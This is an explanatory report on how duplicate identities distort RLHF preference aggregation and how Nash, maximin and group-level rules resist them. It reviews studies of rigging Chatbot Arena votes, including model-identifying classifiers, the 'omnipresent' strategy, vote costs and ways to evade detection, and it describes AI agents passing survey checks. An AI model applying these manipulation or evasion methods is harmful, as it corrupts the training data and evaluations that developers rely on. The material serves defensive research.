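# Group-level Nash and maximin aggregation of annotator preferences as a defence against duplicate identities

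## How a Nash product counts annotators, and what duplicates do to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on the judgements of annotators, the people who compare or rate its outputs. The training system treats each account, or identity, as one annotator, whoever is behind it. If one person or organisation controls several identities, these are called duplicate identities, or Sybils in computer security.

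Under most ways of combining preferences, duplicates give their owner extra influence. One defence is to sort the identities into groups and score how well the trained model serves each group. The developer then chooses the model with the highest product of scores (Nash) or the highest minimum score (maximin). A group's influence no longer depends on how many identities it contains. How far this helps depends on who draws the groups and how easily an attacker can tamper with them.

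### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic pipeline with three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions. Annotators then compare pairs of outputs, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which one annotators prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples outputs from the language model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The result is a policy, the possibly random rule by which the trained model chooses its outputs.

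Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) that an annotator prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. This freedom to shift the scores affects how much duplicates can change the result.

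Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and two annotators, one who always prefers A and one who always prefers B. If they label equally many pairs, each answer wins half the time and the fitted scores are equal. Now the second annotator opens three more accounts and labels in the same way from all of them, so A wins only one comparison in five. The formula turns this into a lead of ln 4, about 1.39 points, for B, and a policy that only maximises the score will always answer B. In practice, developers penalise the policy for straying far from the starting model, which reduces the effect. The pooled data would be the same if the four accounts belonged to four different people.

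Theoretical work on pooled training supports the same conclusion. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, under ideal conditions it favours responses by their Borda score, the rate at which a response beats the alternatives across annotators. In the example, the duplicates lower A's score from 1/2 to 1/5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, within its model, that anonymous RLHF gives every annotator the same benefit as having a randomly drawn labeller answer each query. Someone who holds four of the five accounts would therefore have a 4/5 chance of being drawn for each query.

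The alternative to pooling comparisons is to record which annotator made each one. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what pooling loses. Half of a population values three replies at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons show no difference between the replies, so the fitted model does not favour the middle one, even though it is the only reply that has some value to both halves. Fitting a separate reward function to each half reveals this compromise, but the developer then needs an explicit rule for combining the two functions.

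### Three rules for combining values

Zhong and colleagues call each source of preferences a party. A party may be a single person or a whole group, and the formulas are the same in both cases. Let V₁(π), …, V_M(π) be the values of a policy π to M parties, where a party's value is the average reward it gets from the policy's outputs. The rules are:

- Utilitarian: choose the policy with the highest average, (V₁ + … + V_M)/M.
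- Nash: choose the policy with the highest product, V₁ × … × V_M.
- Maximin, also called egalitarian: choose the policy with the highest minimum, min(V₁, …, V_M).

Many papers write the Nash rule with the M-th root of the product, the geometric mean. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) explains that taking a root preserves order, so the same policy wins. Others maximise the average logarithm of the values, which also selects the same policy. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that this requires every value to be strictly positive.

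Suppose each of the two annotators values their preferred answer at 1 and the other answer at 0, and the policy answers A with probability p. The first annotator's value is then p and the second's is 1 − p. The average is 1/2 whatever p is, so the utilitarian rule doesn't favour any value of p. The Nash product, p(1 − p), is highest at p = 1/2, and so is the smaller of the two values, which the maximin rule maximises.

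With the three extra accounts, the utilitarian average becomes (p + 4(1 − p))/5, which is highest at p = 0. One extra account would have been enough, because the two sides were tied and any surplus moves all the probability to the larger side. The Nash product becomes p(1 − p)⁴. Its logarithm, ln p + 4 ln(1 − p), has zero slope where 1/p = 4/(1 − p), which gives p = 1/5, so the first person keeps some probability, though less than the original 1/2. With k identities on the second person's side, p = 1/(k + 1), so the first extra account lowers p by 1/6, the second by 1/12 and the third by 1/20. Duplicates therefore have diminishing returns under individual-level Nash, but an attacker with enough of them can still bring p arbitrarily close to zero.

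### Copies are exponents

The general statement behind this arithmetic is older than machine learning. John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem, in which parties must agree on one outcome or fall back on a disagreement point. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, restates the theorem. Four conditions single out the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

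- no other feasible outcome is better for some party and worse for none;
- changing the units or the zero of a party's scale makes no difference;
- the numbering of the parties makes no difference;
- removing options that would not have won makes no difference.

Dropping the third condition, symmetry, allows a wider family of solutions, in which each party's gain has its own positive exponent, which serves as that party's weight. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that these weighted solutions are precisely the ones that arise from the symmetric solution by replicating the bargainers. In Vazirani's wording, a player with integer "clout" w fares exactly as if w copies of that player took part. Kalai was not writing about fraud, but the theorem applies directly to duplicate identities, because k copies of a person raise that person's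 exponent from 1 to k. An individual-level Nash rule that gives every identity equal weight therefore lets people, in effect, choose their own weights by creating duplicates.

The figure of one fifth reflects a general result. For two bargainers with exponents α and 1 − α, Anbarci and Sun (2012) prove in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* that each does at least as well as in a lottery that makes the first bargainer dictator with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α. One identity out of five therefore guarantees the first person at least the value of a one-in-five chance of deciding alone. In the example, the two answers are directly opposed, so the first person gets only this minimum. The outcome can be better when good compromises exist.

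All of this assumes a fixed zero point, which in bargaining is the disagreement point. Preference data don't determine one, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to keep all values positive and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. The constant also changes how much duplicates can shift the policy. If c is added to both people's values in the example, the product with four copies peaks at p = (1 − 3c)/5. At c = 0 this is 1/5, at c = 0.2 it is 0.08, and from c = 1/3 upwards the policy never answers A, just as under the utilitarian rule. A Nash objective with a large constant therefore offers little protection against copies.

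### Maximin: immune to copies, exposed to inventions

Repeating a number in a list does not change the list's minimum. With four copies of the second person, or any larger number, individual-level maximin still maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2.

A fake identity can also report different preferences from its owner's. Suppose the second person opens one extra account and answers from it as somebody for whom B is worth 1 and A is worth −8. This identity's value is 1 − 9p. Under maximin, the worst-served identity does best where p = 1 − 9p, so p falls to 1/10. Under the Nash rule, the same account lowers p to about 0.05, a much larger drop than three honest copies caused. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) encounters the same sensitivity in allocation under differential privacy, which limits how much any one individual's data can affect a result. It leaves both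 Nash and maximin for later work because one person at zero forces either objective to zero, whatever the rest of the data look like. Manipulation may not even require a fake account. In the model in *Algorithmic Impact*, an annotator in ordinary pooled RLHF gains by overstating the strength of a real preference, and overstating it further always helps.

A developer can block this trick by rescaling every identity's values to run from 0 to 1, which turns 1 − 9p back into 1 − p. Rescaling doesn't block other kinds of invented values. For example, adding an identity that values only a third answer, C, which neither person wants, makes maximin give each answer a probability of one third. This also hurts the identity's owner, who could use it to sabotage the result but not to gain from it.

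Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting the same vote repeatedly, and strongly false-name-proof if nobody gains by adding votes of any sort. Individual-level maximin is false-name-proof but not strongly so. With three or more options and no limits on what voters may prefer, the only deterministic rules that are strongly false-name-proof ignore the votes. Random rules can respond to votes a little. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a family of them that Vincent Conitzer identified in 2008. Its most responsive member draws two options at random, picks the one that all voters prefer if they are unanimous, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. In the running example this gives p = 1/2 against any number of accounts with any preferences, but it would also give p = 1/2 if a thousand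 real people wanted A and one wanted B.

### Moving the count to groups

Group-level aggregation is meant to fall between these extremes. The developer places the second person's four identities in one group and the first person's identity in another, then computes a value for each group, usually the average over its members' data. The average of four copies of 1 − p is 1 − p, so the product of the group values is again p(1 − p), and group-level Nash again gives p = 1/2.

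| Situation | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity each | any p | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second person has four identical identities | 0 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Second person adds one extreme identity instead | 0 | about 0.05 | 1/10 |
| Four identical identities, placed in one group | any p | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Extreme identity, placed in its owner's group | 0 | 1/10 | 1/6 |

Averaging inside a group cancels the effect of the number of identities, but it only dilutes an identity with extreme values, as the last row shows. The defence therefore still needs a limit on the scale of each identity's values.

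Rules of this form are already in use. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked a sample of US adults for principles that a chatbot should follow, and used the survey platform Polis to sort the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. They scored each proposed principle by the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement, and the effective cut-off for inclusion was 0.723. Consider two hypothetical principles, each supported by about 86% of participants overall. If both groups agree at 86%, the score is 0.74 and the principle is included. If the larger group agrees at 95% and the smaller at 70%, the score is 0.67 and the principle is excluded. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses the maximin counterpart, ranking survey responses by the lowest agreement found in any population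 group, and has GPT-4 draft policy clauses from the top ones.

That product gives the 386 the same total weight as the 708, and would do so even if most of the 708 were duplicates, so the rule discounts real people and fake ones alike. Zhong and colleagues call equal weight per party a normative choice, and a large, honest group may well resent it.

Group-level aggregation also gives an attacker new methods, because influence now comes from groups. One is splitting, or registering one body of annotators as several groups to gain weight. Kalai had already noticed this move among bargainers, according to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986). Another is infiltration, or placing identities inside somebody else's group to change that group's value. Whoever controls how the groups are defined, or how the system sorts people into them, can also decide much of the result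 before anyone answers a question.

Fixing the groups does not remove all of the organiser's power either. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) changed only who judged which item, keeping each annotator's workload and each item's gender mix constant and using only truthful judgements of chatbot safety. In one split of the data, the share of new items that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%; in another, it rose from zero to 5%.

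## Duplicate and automated raters in real preference data

The arithmetic of copies assumes that someone can obtain extra identities and has a reason to use them. Three kinds of abuse could bring them into preference data: one person may run many accounts, many real people may agree or be paid to answer the same way, or a program may answer in a person's place. Automation makes duplicates easier to create, because a program can run a thousand accounts almost as easily as one, but the two don't always occur together. If a thousand paid participants each let a chatbot answer for them, each account still belongs to a different person.

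### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed studies are of Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and now Arena), a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to these votes, which have the same form as the comparisons used to train a reward model.

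To promote a particular model, an attacker must first recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words that 22 models used in reply to the same prompts. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers detected a target model with more than 95% accuracy, at a one-time cost of about $440. The team then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who voted for the target whenever the classifier detected it and otherwise abstained.

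| Move up the simulated leaderboard | Votes cast | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of the effort goes into waiting. With about 130 models and random pairing, a given model appears in roughly one battle in 65.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can also raise a target model's ranking by voting in battles that don't include it. Bradley–Terry scores are fitted jointly, so a vote between two models also shifts the scores of models that have met them. For example, votes against a rival ranked just above the target help the target. Their "omnipresent" attacker therefore identifies both models in every battle and casts whichever vote helps the target most.

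In an idealised simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, this strategy raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a rigged battle. All the targets were fairly small models, and in the stress tests the target started in 92nd place, so these gains don't carry over to the top of the table. A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that sometimes misidentified the models. In that test, the stronger version of the attack raised the target by about five places. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's ranking.

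### Defences against rigged votes

Min and colleagues tested three defences. One suspends users who keep giving the same response, such as abstaining whenever the target is absent. It removed 80% of the simpler attacker's gains, but an attacker can avoid it by varying those responses. Another compares each user's votes with the normal pattern. It caught the stronger omnipresent attack until the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, which reduced detection to 20% and cut the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%.

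The remaining defence ignores accounts, since an attacker may have many, and discards votes for a model that is a clear underdog based on past results. Even when it discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the omnipresent attacks moved their target model up six or seven places.

Both teams reported the weakness to Arena's developers in August and September 2024. The site already had bot protection from the security company Cloudflare, limits on how often people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. While working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the developers began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that distinguishes people from bots. They said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

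Later work suggests that an attacker can change the top rankings with very few well-chosen votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest change that would replace the top model. Reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough. Nine added votes were still enough when every one went to the model that already had the higher score, so a filter for surprising votes would have missed them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) likewise found that removing 0.003% of votes could change the top rankings.

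These are worst cases. A visitor to Arena can't choose which two models are compared, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes of similar size barely affected the overall ranking. In MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 comparisons curated by experts, adding up to 5% more comparisons never changed the leader. Rankings are also unusually easy to change, because two nearly tied models can swap places after a tiny change in score. An effect on a ranking therefore doesn't imply that nine comparisons would noticeably change a trained model's behaviour.

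People outside the AI industry now have a financial reason to rig votes on Arena. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a betting market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The market pays out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Castle sells bot detection and so has an interest in the threat, but under the terms of the bet, a trader could profit from rigged votes.

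### From the leaderboard to training data

Votes on a leaderboard can also end up in training data. *InterPol* (2026), another simulation of ranking manipulation, used a public set of about 140,000 Arena comparisons released in July 2025. A developer could use the same set to fit a reward model. Arena's policy of April 2026 also allows it to share conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which criticised unequal access to Arena data, Singh, Nan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such data raises a model's win rates. Rigged votes could therefore influence a model as well as its rank, but the rigging studies were offline simulations and do not show that this has happened.

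Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms, two collections of human judgements of AI outputs. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to weak opinions, wording and differing interpretations, and do not suggest that the annotators were fake. A developer who treats inconsistent answers as evidence of bots would therefore remove real people, and could change the result considerably.

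### Surveys and paid annotation

Developers recruit some annotators through the same platforms that supply survey respondents, such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Survey research is therefore the closest evidence on how many paid annotators are real, distinct people.

Many surveys include attention checks, questions that a careless respondent is likely to get wrong. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent whose answers were coherent enough to pass as human. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), Westwood found that language models passed attention checks almost every time. *The Race* tested AI agents on a broader set of checks and found that some survey pages contain metadata from which an agent can work out the expected answer without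 understanding the question.

Other checks work better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited people through Prolific, cites a benchmark in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of 240 AI-agent runs. Almost none of the respondents connected from the kind of server address agents typically use. Such a check slows an attacker but doesn't stop one who can keep opening accounts, since at a 17% pass rate each success takes about six attempts.

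Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that concluded chatbots were not yet doing so. Prolific employs one author of the reply and two of the study, and each team also includes a former adviser to the company. Natalia Pinzón, an outside specialist, told Retraction Watch that the study was rigorous but that the wider problem includes coordinated fraud by humans.

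More recent evidence from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who looked beyond a single platform in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, points the other way. In a commentary on their results, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write that agents posing as humans are already corrupting survey data. Ordinary participants send them to earn a few dollars without doing the work. The high pass rates Westwood measured in the laboratory show what an agent can do, but they don't settle the dispute with Rothschild and colleagues, which is largely about how many people use one.

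Bots have also submitted answers to a consultation about measures such as banning disposable vapes, as Sarwar (2026) reports in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*. The researchers involved call it the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

Plain duplicates also occur. *Generative Gap Filling* removed two from 501 completed surveys, the only count available here. Careful fraud would be harder to count, and *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* warns that fraudsters can submit many responses while posing as several valid participants.

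Researchers have found duplicates and automated answers in surveys, and survey specialists report coordinated human fraud. The vote-rigging studies on Arena simulated their attacks. None of this work documents duplicate accounts, coordinated annotators or automated answers in preference data that a developer used to train a model, or measures how often paid annotators share or sell their accounts. Developers have good reason to take the threat seriously, but its size in training data is unknown.

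### Checking identities instead

The direct alternative to changing the aggregation rule is to make extra identities hard to obtain. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, most research platforms ask for little proof that a participant is human. A platform can ask for more, such as an email address, a phone number or an identity document.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues give a formula for what such measures achieve. Suppose an attack needs N actions and the site allows m actions per account. The attacker then needs N/m accounts, rounded up, and pays

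(number of accounts × price per account) + (N × price per action) + cost of the classifier.

Identity checks raise the price per account, rate limits raise the number of accounts an attacker needs, and CAPTCHAs raise the price per action. If each account may enter 100 battles, an attacker who needs 206,000 battles to move a model from fifth place to first needs 2,060 accounts. These would cost $2,060 at a hypothetical $1 each, or $41,200 at $20 each. The omnipresent attack is much harder to make too expensive, because it can cast a useful vote in almost every battle. If 500 votes are enough, it needs only five accounts.

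Refusing repeated prompts can cost an attacker more than any of this. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that retraining the classifier for each new prompt would add about $2.20, or roughly $453,000 over 206,000 battles. The defence may fail if the target model's answers carry a hidden watermark that the attacker can detect. It also does not apply to ordinary paid annotation, where the developer usually chooses the prompts and the annotator does not need to identify a model.

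A personhood credential is a stricter identity check designed to reveal less. An issuer, such as a government office or a company that scans irises, confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold a credential. The person's device can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without disclosing a name. In a typical design, the device also produces a pseudonym that stays the same on one site but is different on every other. The site can refuse a second registration because it would produce the same pseudonym, and two sites can't easily tell that they have the same user.

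This would stop one person acting alone from opening a thousand accounts, and would stop a bot operator without access to real people's credentials. But it would also burden honest users. The issuer may have to store documents or biometric data, which can leak. People without papers or a suitable phone may be unable to register, and others may refuse. Even an ordinary login can change the data because, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out, people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

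Excluding honest annotators also matters for group-level aggregation. In a group with 20 honest annotators and five infiltrators who have obtained valid credentials, the infiltrators make up 20% of the members. If only eight of the honest annotators can or will verify themselves, that share rises to 38%, which increases the infiltrators' influence over the group's average. A check that keeps out attackers in general can therefore still make it easier to capture a small group whose members often lack identity documents.

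Rented and bought accounts pass all these checks because the checks establish who registered an account, not who answers from it. A verified person can hand over a password, lend a phone or follow a buyer's instructions. Castle describes how attackers could keep pools of aged accounts with normal-looking histories and reuse them whenever a profitable target appears. Repeated face scans would make handing over an account harder and reduce privacy further, but they wouldn't stop the owner from entering the buyer's answers.

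Identity checks also don't prevent raters from using chatbots to answer. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting isn't proof of chatbot use.

An attacker on Arena has to pay for every account, but an attacker on a paid annotation platform can use each account's wages to cover its rent. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could hire many real users to cast legitimate-looking votes and avoid detection entirely. These users would all pass a personhood check. Voting rules that tolerate a limited number of fake voters do not account for them either, because they are real people. Group-level aggregation limits their combined weight only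 if the developer places them in the same group.

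## How much a group's size should count: results from bargaining theory

Placing several people in one group reduces their combined weight, whether they are colluding or merely similar. Bargaining theorists studied this effect long before anyone trained a language model on human preferences. Labour unions, political parties and federations negotiate as groups, and anyone modelling these negotiations has to decide whether a group counts once or once per member.

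### The joint-bargaining paradox

Suppose three people must agree on how to divide a dollar, and get nothing if they fail. The Nash rule maximises the product of their shares, so each person gets a third. If two of them bargain as one party, the rule gives each of the two parties half. The two partners then get a quarter each, and the outsider's share rises from a third to a half.

The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this effect in 1977. Economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox, because people usually join forces to become stronger. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga repeat an explanation by Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues that a group bargaining as one party trades several "rights to talk" for one, which benefits the outsiders.

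Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, proposed a general rule with this property, which applies the Nash solution both between groups and within them. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write it as a product in which each person's gain has the exponent 1/c, where c is the size of that person's group. The exponents in any group add up to 1, so every group has the same total weight. Bergantiños and colleagues also show that this is the only rule that satisfies Nash's conditions with symmetry replaced by two requirements. Interchangeable members of a group must get the same amount, and groups dividing a dollar must get equal totals, however many members each has.

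This is nearly the same as group-level Nash aggregation. The exponent 1/c turns a group's value into the geometric mean of its members' values, whereas a developer would usually take the ordinary average. The two are equal when all members have the same values, but the geometric mean is more sensitive to one extreme identity. In the earlier example, where an extreme identity was placed in its owner's group, the probability of answer A fell to 0.1 with the ordinary average. With the geometric mean, it falls to about 0.07.

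The paradox also depends on the partners acting as one. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, reports an earlier result with Watanabe that when people bargain over a dollar, forming a coalition changes nobody's share if its members can still act individually. Partners may also gain by changing how they bargain. In Imai's example, two of three people value money at its square root, which makes them cautious, and the Nash rule gives them a quarter each, or half together. If one equally cautious person represents both, their joint share drops to a third. But a contract can divide the pair's winnings so that one partner's satisfaction rises in proportion to the total. That partner then bargains harder, and if everyone is patient, the pair's joint share rises to two thirds.

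Annotators whom a developer has merged into a group can't choose to act individually, so they bear the full loss of weight. But like Imai's partners, they may still gain by presenting different preferences.

### Leaving a group

Since merging reduces players' combined weight, splitting increases it. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study a game in which each member of a group decides whether to stay or to leave and bargain alone. They calculate the payoffs with the Owen value, a formula that shares the proceeds between groups and then within them. When everyone must agree on how to divide a dollar, this formula gives each group an equal share.

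If six people form two groups of three, each person gets 1/6. If one member leaves the first group, there are three groups, and the leaver gets 1/3. The two who remain in the first group still get 1/6 each, while each member of the other group drops to 1/9. If a second member leaves the first group, all three of its original members get 1/4 each, and each member of the other group gets 1/12. The members of the other group now have the same reason to split up. If they all do, no groups remain and everyone gets 1/6 again.

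Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that when members of one group keep switching to whichever option gives them more, they eventually reach a point where nobody wants to switch. In the dollar example, they reach that point only when the group has effectively dissolved. A training system that let annotators register new groups freely would therefore give even honest people a reason to undo its grouping.

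In an earlier version of their paper, *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños and colleagues note that the paradox matters less when members cannot leave their group. Their example is a negotiation over greenhouse gas emissions in which each country is a group of local governments.

### Chae and Moulin's family of weights

Counting every group once and counting every member once both belong to a larger family of rules. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004; journal version 2010) model bargaining between groups and ask which solutions satisfy consistency along with certain invariance and monotonicity properties. In bargaining theory, consistency usually means that if some parties leave with their agreed payoffs, applying the same rule to the remaining parties gives them what they had already agreed. Invariance properties require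 the outcome to stay the same when certain features of the problem change, and monotonicity properties restrict the direction in which payoffs can move.

Chae and Moulin find that these conditions leave a family of solutions, each with its own constant α ≥ 0. A group with c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α.

The constant α determines how fast a group's power grows with its size. At α = 0, all groups have equal power, as in Chae and Heidhues's rule. At α = 1, power is proportional to headcount, so a group of identical people has the same weight as under individual-level Nash. At α = 1/2, a group needs four times as many members to have twice the power. When α is above 1, power grows faster than headcount.

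In the dollar example, when two people merge, their party has weight 2^α against the outsider's 1. Each partner gets 1/4 at α = 0, about 0.29 at α = 1/2, and 1/3 at α = 1. They would also have got 1/3 each separately. At α = 2 each gets 0.4, so they gain by merging. In this example, the paradox occurs only when α is below 1.

The value of α can also decide whether a principle passes. Collective Constitutional AI gave equal weight to its opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. With α = 1/2, the larger group would have about 58% of the total weight, and with α = 1 it would have 65%. The earlier hypothetical principle, supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one, has a weighted geometric mean score of 0.82 at α = 0, 0.83 at α = 1/2 and 0.853 at α = 1. The cut-off on this scale was 0.850, so the principle would pass only if size counted in full.

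### Letting members keep their say

*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) describes a negotiation procedure that gives larger groups more influence. Each group first picks a member at random to propose a division, and the other members vote on it. If every group approves its own proposal, a second random draw selects one for the other groups to vote on. After a rejection, there may be another round, or the proposer or their whole group may drop out.

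In an earlier model, each group had the same chance of having its proposal selected. Vidal-Puga makes the chance proportional to the group's size, so people who join a group keep their individual chances of making the final proposal.

Vidal-Puga tests the change on a three-person economy that other economists had used to study the paradox. Two of the people have private information that makes it harder for them to cooperate. Each can expect about 1.135 units when they bargain separately. If they bargain as a group, each can expect 1.125 when groups have equal chances and 1.167 when chances are proportional to size. In the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) extends the result by showing that the paradox disappears in all convex games, where a person adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one.

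But the same feature rewards members who contribute nothing. Suppose two people must both agree before they can divide a dollar, and each expects half. The second person then brings in a third participant who adds nothing to any coalition. If the second and third participants form a group, Vidal-Puga's formula gives the group 2/3 and the first person 1/3. Vidal-Puga defends this kind of result by arguing that such participants may have some bargaining power of their own. But if the third participant is just the second person's duplicate account, that person has gained a sixth of the dollar by creating it.

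### Duplicates and splitting together

The formula c^α lets us calculate how much an attacker can gain from duplicates, from splitting and from both. The results below are derived from the formula and are not published theorems about duplicate identities. They assume that all the attacker's identities report the same preferences.

Suppose the attacker starts with a group of c identities, whose weight is c^α.

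- Multiplying the identities in the group by k gives a weight of (kc)^α, which is k^α times the original.
- Splitting the original membership into k equal groups gives a total weight of k × (c/k)^α, which is k^(1 − α) times the original.
- Creating enough duplicates to fill k groups of c identities gives a total weight of k × c^α, which is k times the original.

Reducing α makes duplicates inside a group less useful but makes splitting the group more useful by the same factor, so the gain from doing both does not depend on α.

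The table gives the results for k = 4. The attacker's group wants answer B, one honest group wants answer A, and both groups start with four members. The honest group has weight 1, and w is the attacker's total weight in the same units. The probability p of answer A is 1/(1 + w), as with copies in the earlier example.

| Attack | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | w = 1, p = 1/2 | w = 1, p = 1/2 | w = 1, p = 1/2 |
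| Four times as many identities, one group | w = 1, p = 1/2 | w = 2, p = 1/3 | w = 4, p = 1/5 |
| Same identities, split into four groups | w = 4, p = 1/5 | w = 2, p = 1/3 | w = 1, p = 1/2 |
| Four times as many identities, four groups | w = 4, p = 1/5 | w = 4, p = 1/5 | w = 4, p = 1/5 |

The middle value, α = 1/2, halves the gain from either attack on its own, but an attacker who can do both still gets the full factor of four. Values above 1 don't help either. At α = 2, splitting would reduce the attacker's weight, but quadrupling the identities in one group would multiply its weight by 16 and lower p to 1/17.

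No other formula based on group size can remove both kinds of gain. If duplicates never add weight, a group of four weighs the same as a group of one. Its four members can then quadruple their total weight by splitting into single-member groups, unless all groups have zero weight.

Maximin avoids this particular trade-off because duplicating a group doesn't change the result, just as duplicating an identity doesn't. To change the result, an attacker would have to invent a group with different values.

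For the Nash rule, the best choice of α depends partly on whether identities or groups are easier to create. Suppose an honest group has 1,000 members, identities cost $1 each, and an attacker has $10,000. If registering a group costs $100, the attacker can afford 99 single-identity groups. At α = 0, these groups together have 99 times the honest group's weight, and p falls to 0.01. At α = 1, the best attack is to register one group and fill it with 9,900 identities, which lowers p only to about 0.09.

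If registering a group costs $2,000 instead, α = 0 becomes the better defence. The attacker can afford four groups at α = 0, which gives p = 0.2, or one group of 8,000 identities at α = 1, which gives p = 0.11. As a rough rule, equal weights for groups are the better defence when creating a new group costs more than buying enough identities to match an honest group, which is about $1,000 here. If the developer fixes the groups in advance and nobody can create new ones, α = 0 is the better defence against duplicates.

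### The same trade-off in block rewards

Designers of cryptocurrencies have a similar problem. Bitcoin relies on miners, who use computers to compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions and earns a reward. A miner can open many accounts, and several miners can combine their machines behind one account. Designers want neither move to increase anyone's reward.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, consider rules that take each account's computing power, or hash rate, and determine its expected reward. They prove that the proportional rule, under which an account with 10% of the computing power can expect 10% of the reward, is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

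- rewards depend on computing power, not on names;
- the rule pays out the whole reward;
- no miner gains by splitting computing power among several accounts;
- merging never makes every member of a coalition better off when they share its reward in proportion to their computing power.

The theorem also assumes that miners care only about their average reward and that rewards are never negative.

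The proof begins with accounts that each have one unit of computing power. The first two conditions require them to receive equal shares. If a miner with five units received more than five single-unit accounts combined, the owners of five such accounts could all gain by merging. If the miner received less, the miner could gain by splitting into five accounts. The reward must therefore be exactly five times that of a single-unit account. Chen and colleagues extend this argument to accounts of all sizes by induction.

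Rules based on other powers of the hash rate reward either splitting or merging. If rewards are proportional to square roots, two miners with four units each get half the reward. If one of them splits into four single-unit accounts, its share rises to two thirds, the same gain as splitting at α = 1/2 in the table. If rewards are proportional to squares, splitting doesn't help but merging does. When one miner has two units and two others have one each, the two smaller miners together get a third of the reward, but they get half if they merge.

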